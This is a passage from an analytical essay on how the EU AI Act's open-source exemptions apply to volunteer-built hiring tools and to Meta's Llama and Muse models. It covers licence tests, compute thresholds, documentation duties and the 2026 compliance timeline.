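As in the drafts, charging nothing does not in itself protect them, but a system counts as placed on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Researchers who post the classifier alongside a paper and earn nothing from it are probably not engaged in commercial activity. On general-purpose models, Hugging Face's guide for developers, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, similarly describes many scientific projects and non-commercial development as outside the Act. The argument that the release is non-commercial is much weaker if a company's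 researchers publish the classifier to attract customers.

The Act also covers putting a system into service, which still requires no commercial activity. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, an annotated copy of the Act, defines this as supplying the system "for first use directly to the deployer", or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. Researchers who give the classifier to a city's personnel office to screen applicants would therefore become providers of a high-risk system, and so would a university that used its own classifier to hire staff. Posting the classifier in a public repository probably does not count, since "directly" suggests a particular recipient, but the wording is not conclusive.

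Margaret Hartnett, co-founder of Progressio AI, gives the example of an open-source emotion recognition system whose provider tests it in real-world conditions before placing it on the market. She considers the provider exempt from the usual high-risk duties at that stage. But researchers who tried their classifier on real job applicants would still need a testing plan under Article 60.

The volunteers might instead label the classifier as unsuitable for hiring. Under Article 25, a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exception resembles the one France drafted in 2022. It could help the publishers of a general chatbot, but such a label would hardly be credible on a tool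 that only scores CVs.

If the volunteers become high-risk providers, they face much the same duties as a company. The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized enterprises simplify their documentation and parts of their quality management, but this, like France's 2022 exception, may not help a loose group of volunteers. The group therefore has a reason to publish only the weights, without the interface. That would reduce its legal risk without making the classifier any safer for job applicants.

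### What applies in December 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Hugging Face's guide. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment did not delay any of these dates.

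It did postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for systems in listed areas such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Article 25 is among the postponed provisions, so nobody needs a written agreement for the hiring tool yet.

The main reasons for the delay were missing technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

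High-risk systems already on the market or in service when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the volunteers supply the classifier to private employers before December 2027, they may never owe the high-risk duties as long as they don't significantly change it, but they will probably owe them if they keep improving it. This gives open-source projects a reason to avoid improvements, even though their users depend on regular maintenance.

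The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market, including open-source ones, had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

### Does the exemption reward poor documentation?

In *A Frankenstein-like approach* (Open Future, 2023), published six days after the political deal, Paul Keller criticised the exemption for open models. He thought the tiered duties in the leaked compromise text were already very close to what the July coalition had proposed, but lawmakers had then added the exemption, which allowed open models to be less transparent and less well documented than closed ones.

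Keller considered the exempted duties good practice for any well-run open-source project and fairly easy to meet. Lifting them would do little for such projects and would give other companies a reason to use open licences to avoid documentation. Keller proposed keeping the exemption for systems and dropping it for models. The final text is worded differently from the leaked version, but it still lifts the documentation duties that Keller wanted to keep.

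Lawmakers justify the exemptions in Recital 102 on the ground that models under an open licence "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if the developer publishes the weights and information on the architecture and use. This makes some sense for the information owed to companies, because they can test an open model themselves and read the published instructions, but it is less convincing for the technical documentation. Weights do not reveal how the developer trained and tested a model or what the evaluations found, and lawmakers concede in Recital 104 that they may reveal little about the training data.

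The training-data summary partly answers Bender's objection that only the original developer can document the data. But it may be too general for the hiring-tool company, which must show that the data behind a high-risk system meets the Act's quality criteria. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build on these models can complain to the Commission. They can complain only about breaches, though, and the provider of an exempt open model does not breach Article 53 by leaving out the technical documentation.

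Evidence from Hugging Face suggests that good documentation is less common than Keller's argument implies. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that Kapitsaki examined 11,682 popular dataset cards and found that only 3.47% described their source data. Mamirov and colleagues checked 100 model cards and usually found technical details, but little on safety. Many of these projects may not be what Keller meant by well run, but the figures weaken the case for relying on voluntary documentation.

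### How often developers on Hugging Face mention the Act

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also did their own study of how developers respond to the Act, published in November 2026. They collected the public models, datasets and demo applications created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. They searched the repository cards, discussions and change descriptions for the Act's name, its abbreviation "AIA" and its official number. Two people then classified the results by hand and removed false matches, many of which came from "aia", the language code for Arosi.

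Of more than 4.2 million cards, 1,394 (about 0.033%) mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,129 claimed that the project complied or stated who was responsible for compliance, often in a sentence or two and without explaining how. Nine claimed that the Act or part of it did not apply. One of these relied on a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, which comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, not the Act.

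Only 41 discussions mentioned the Act. Fifteen alleged violations, but one user had started ten of these, and others reported that user as spam in three cases. In another discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had deprecated both models partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements". This gives some support to Engler's prediction that regulation would discourage open releases, but it is a single case, and the owners also wanted to tidy up their range of models.

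The 0.033% figure does not measure compliance. A developer can publish a training-data summary without mentioning the Act, or keep compliance documents on another website. Many of the repositories' developers probably have no obligations under the Act for that work, because the repositories contain narrow models, datasets or non-commercial work. The count also includes unsupported claims of compliance. To measure compliance, researchers would have to identify the general-purpose models on the EU market and check whether each provider has a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

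The researchers suspect that some developers stay silent because they rely on the open-source exemption, and that many may be mistaken. They cite an earlier study by Stalnaker and colleagues, which found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable licence. A provider cannot use the exemption without a licence that grants the necessary rights, even if anyone can download the weights.

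## Llama and Meta: which models count as open source

Meta has offered the weights of its Llama language models since 2023. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls the models open source, but Meta's own licence restricts what people may do with them. The exemption for general-purpose models requires a licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution". Whether Llama qualifies depends on how strictly the Commission reads those words.

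### The Commission's tests

On 18 July 2025, the European Commission set out its reading of the Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has promised to update them as technology and markets change. In May 2026, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered the July 2025 version. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines on these models, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text, so it is weak evidence that the guidelines were revised.

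As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes about that much compute. The Commission changed the threshold it had first proposed after deciding that some of its smaller example models, trained by academic groups and research non-profits, were not typical of what the Act should cover. If the volunteers' language model is small enough, they may therefore have no obligations for it even without the exemption.

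For larger models, the licence must grant four rights. A provider whose licence lacks any of them loses the exemption.

- **Access:** anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for safety reasons, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- **Use:** the provider does not charge for use or restrict it, except by requiring attribution and comparable licence terms for copies.
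- **Modification:** anyone may alter the model for free.
- **Distribution:** anyone may pass on the model or a modified version, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the original developer.

The Commission says a licence does not count as open source if, for example, it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses, or requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users.

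Providers may, however, forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that do not single out particular groups. Allowing such restrictions departs from the ordinary meaning of open source, and some Open RAIL licences might qualify as a result.

The provider must also not make money from access to the model. Besides a purchase price, the European Commission's examples of monetisation include dual licensing, in which academics use a model for free and companies pay, and hosting a model only on the provider's own site behind a paywall or next to paid advertisements. Requiring users to buy support to make the model work also counts. Requiring personal data counts too, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially.

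The Commission does not count optional support or premium versions as monetisation, as long as the model itself stays free. Parliament was stricter in 2023, when it listed selling technical support as a sign of commercial activity. Under the Commission's approach, the volunteers could charge the hiring-tool company for help and keep the exemption, but a large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services could keep it too.

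Under the guidelines, the published information on a model's use must cover at least its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limits, and what a company needs to build it into a product. The exemption does not depend on publishing the training data or code.

### Llama's licence, clause by clause

OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a British organisation that promotes open technology, describes the licence Meta wrote for Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone with more than 700 million monthly users must seek a commercial licence from Meta, on undisclosed terms. The Commission lists almost exactly this clause among the terms that disqualify a licence, so the Llama 2 licence does not count as open source. If Meta charged for the commercial licence, that would probably count as monetisation too. Meta kept the threshold in its later Llama licences.

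Llama 2's licence also forbids using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. The ban protects Meta's commercial position and has no obvious safety purpose, so it would probably disqualify the licence by itself. Meta lifted it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

The acceptable-use policy is harder to judge. Meta says its restrictions help ensure responsible use. The Commission could easily accept a ban on using Llama to develop weapons, but it would have to check whether each of the other restrictions is proportionate to a significant risk. A single disproportionate restriction might disqualify the licence.

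Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 under its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). The accompanying use policy also withholds the rights to the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there. They may still use products that contain these models. The exclusion conflicts with the requirement that anyone interested can obtain the model, though Meta might argue that it never placed these models on the EU market.

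Failing the licence test does not make Llama illegal, but it means Meta owes the same documentation as the provider of a closed model. This may seem harsh for the 700-million-user clause, which affects only a few very large companies. The volunteers and the hiring-tool company can inspect the weights equally well despite the clause, and lawmakers justified the exemption mainly by the transparency of open models. But the clause lets Meta set the terms on which its largest competitors can use the model. A company that keeps this kind of control is running a commercial licensing scheme, and Meta can afford to produce the documentation.

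### Why an open licence would not exempt Llama 3.1 405B

For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a better licence would not help. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives:

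6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta trained the model with almost four times the 10^25 FLOP above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Even if Meta re-released the model under a standard open licence, it would still have to provide the documentation and meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

Meta could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* says a provider can do. In December 2026, that argument would be plausible for a model from 2024. If the Commission accepted it, the duties for systemic risk would end and the licence would matter again.

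People who adapt Llama rarely take on Meta's duties. The European Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than any volunteer group could pay for. Volunteers who fine-tuned the model on CVs would not become providers of a general-purpose model, but they might become providers of a high-risk system.

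### Two open-weight models from 2026

Meta's newer models belong to a family called Muse. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Meta published Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants all four rights. Glimmer should qualify for the exemption if Meta has published the required information about its use and the model does not pose a systemic risk.

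By the formula used above, a model of Glimmer's size would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 56 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Glimmer is therefore probably below the threshold. The estimate is uncertain because Meta distilled Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark, training it to imitate that model, and the Commission might count some of Muse Spark's computation.

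Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October 2026, is much larger, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. This suggests that others must pay or get permission. If so, the licence fails for much the same reason as Llama's.

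Constantin wrote that the AI Act's exemption is built around Meta's practice of opening its weaker models and keeping its strongest closed. That fairly describes Glimmer's position, but Muse Spark Open probably gets no exemption, even though anyone can download its weights.

### Open-washing and the value of partial openness

Critics use "open-washing" to mean describing restricted technology as open source. OpenUK notes that the *New York Times* and *The Economist* covered such accusations against Meta in 2024. The Open Source Initiative cannot stop the practice, because it holds no trade mark on "open source". The Commission's tests limit what a company can gain from open-washing under the AI Act, because the exemption does not depend on what the company calls its model.

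The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, from October 2024, requires developers to publish more than the Act does. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and developers must release the training code and enough information about the training data to recreate the system. Llama does not meet this definition. Neither does R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although it would pass the Commission's licence test because DeepSeek published its weights under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence. By July 2026, only five models had passed the Open Source Initiative's validation.

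Most models described as open appear to be only partially open. OpenUK cites a 2024 survey by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse of Radboud University, which rated 14 parts of more than 45 models as open, partially open or closed. Most of the models that developers called open had open weights at best. Their work has grown into the European Open Source AI Index, which covered 123 models in July 2026 and ranked Llama, Mistral's models and Alibaba's Qwen well below leaders such as BLOOM. These ratings cover much more than licences, so they do not show how many models would fail the Commission's licence test.

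Another index casts doubt on the assumption lawmakers made in granting the exemption, that an open licence and published weights ensure a high level of transparency. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators, and the average in December 2025 was 41. IBM scored 95. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both had published prominent models under standard open licences. The index rates companies rather than individual models, so this evidence is indirect.

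OpenUK nevertheless defends partly open releases. It worked with Meta on the launch of Llama 2 and so has a stake in the question, but it never called the model open source and preferred the term "open innovation". It argues mainly that such releases give developers a model they could not afford to train. Meta licensed the first Llama for research only, but it leaked within a week, and outside developers improved on it so fast that someone at Google wrote "we have no moat" in a memo that also leaked. Partial openness can also help others build something more open. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, yet its documentation was good enough for Hugging Face to start work on an open version within days.

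These benefits are a good reason to welcome Llama, but they do not show that Meta should be exempt. Developers who build on Llama would also benefit from better documentation. The case for an exemption would be stronger if having to document its models made Meta stop publishing weights. Engler worried about this happening with small groups, but it is much less plausible for a company of Meta's size.

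Some researchers would rather rate each part of a model than decide whether the whole is open source. Lawmakers could apply this idea to the Act by lifting a duty only when the provider has already published the information concerned. Muller and Rebrean suggested something similar in 2023 by asking for a separate decision on each duty. Lifting duties this way would be fairer to Llama, because its user threshold doesn't affect what information is published, and stricter on poorly documented models under standard licences. It would also be more work for the authorities than checking a licence.

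### Meta's case for openness and against EU rules

In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued for Meta that developers need models they can adapt and run themselves, that public scrutiny makes models safer, and that open release prevents a few companies from holding all the power. He also argued that open release suits Meta's business, because the company does not depend on selling access to models for its income and wants to avoid relying on a competitor's closed platform.

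A month later, Zuckerberg and Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, warned in a joint statement that rules against theoretical harms would hold back new technologies such as open-source AI. But Axios reported in July 2024 that Meta was withholding its multimodal models from the EU mainly because of concerns about data-protection law and whether it could train on Europeans' data, which would apply equally to a closed model.

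In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was on the wrong path, that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, and that parts of it went far beyond the Act. These complaints apply equally to closed models, and Kaplan did not ask for different treatment of open ones. Mistral, which also publishes weights, committed to the Code the same month, so publishing weights did not in itself prevent a company from signing.

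Meta is still subject to the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. The European Commission expects companies that do not sign to show by other means how they comply, for example by comparing their measures with those in the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a report from the civil-society project CADE, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when these fail.

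Meta's commitment to openness has wavered since then. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta might have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, the company released the first Muse Spark as a closed model, though it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) described the release as a break from Meta's approach with Llama. By August, Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026).

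Zuckerberg defended wide access again that summer in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent tool for breaking into computers, nearly every system would be at risk, but if everyone had one, people could use it to find and repair weaknesses. He was more cautious about biological and chemical weapons, where there are few precedents, but noted that people have long been able to make harmful compounds and have rarely done so.

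The argument about computer security assumes that defenders can repair systems as quickly as attackers can exploit them. It is weaker for biological weapons because vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software updates. The argument is also mostly about access, which Meta could provide through a free app without publishing weights.

In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder, its strongest model, and kept it closed. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told reporters that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing safety and capabilities, as Constantin reported. Meta thus accepts part of Bas's 2023 argument, that releasing weights becomes harder to justify as models become more capable.

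Meta's objections to the EU's rules therefore seem to be mostly about regulating models in general. The statement with Ek is the clearest evidence that openness matters too, and some duties are harder to meet once others have downloaded the weights. But Meta's reasons for rejecting the Code would apply equally to Muse Wonder. Even if lawmakers extended the open-source exemption to models with systemic risk, Meta's strongest model would not benefit.
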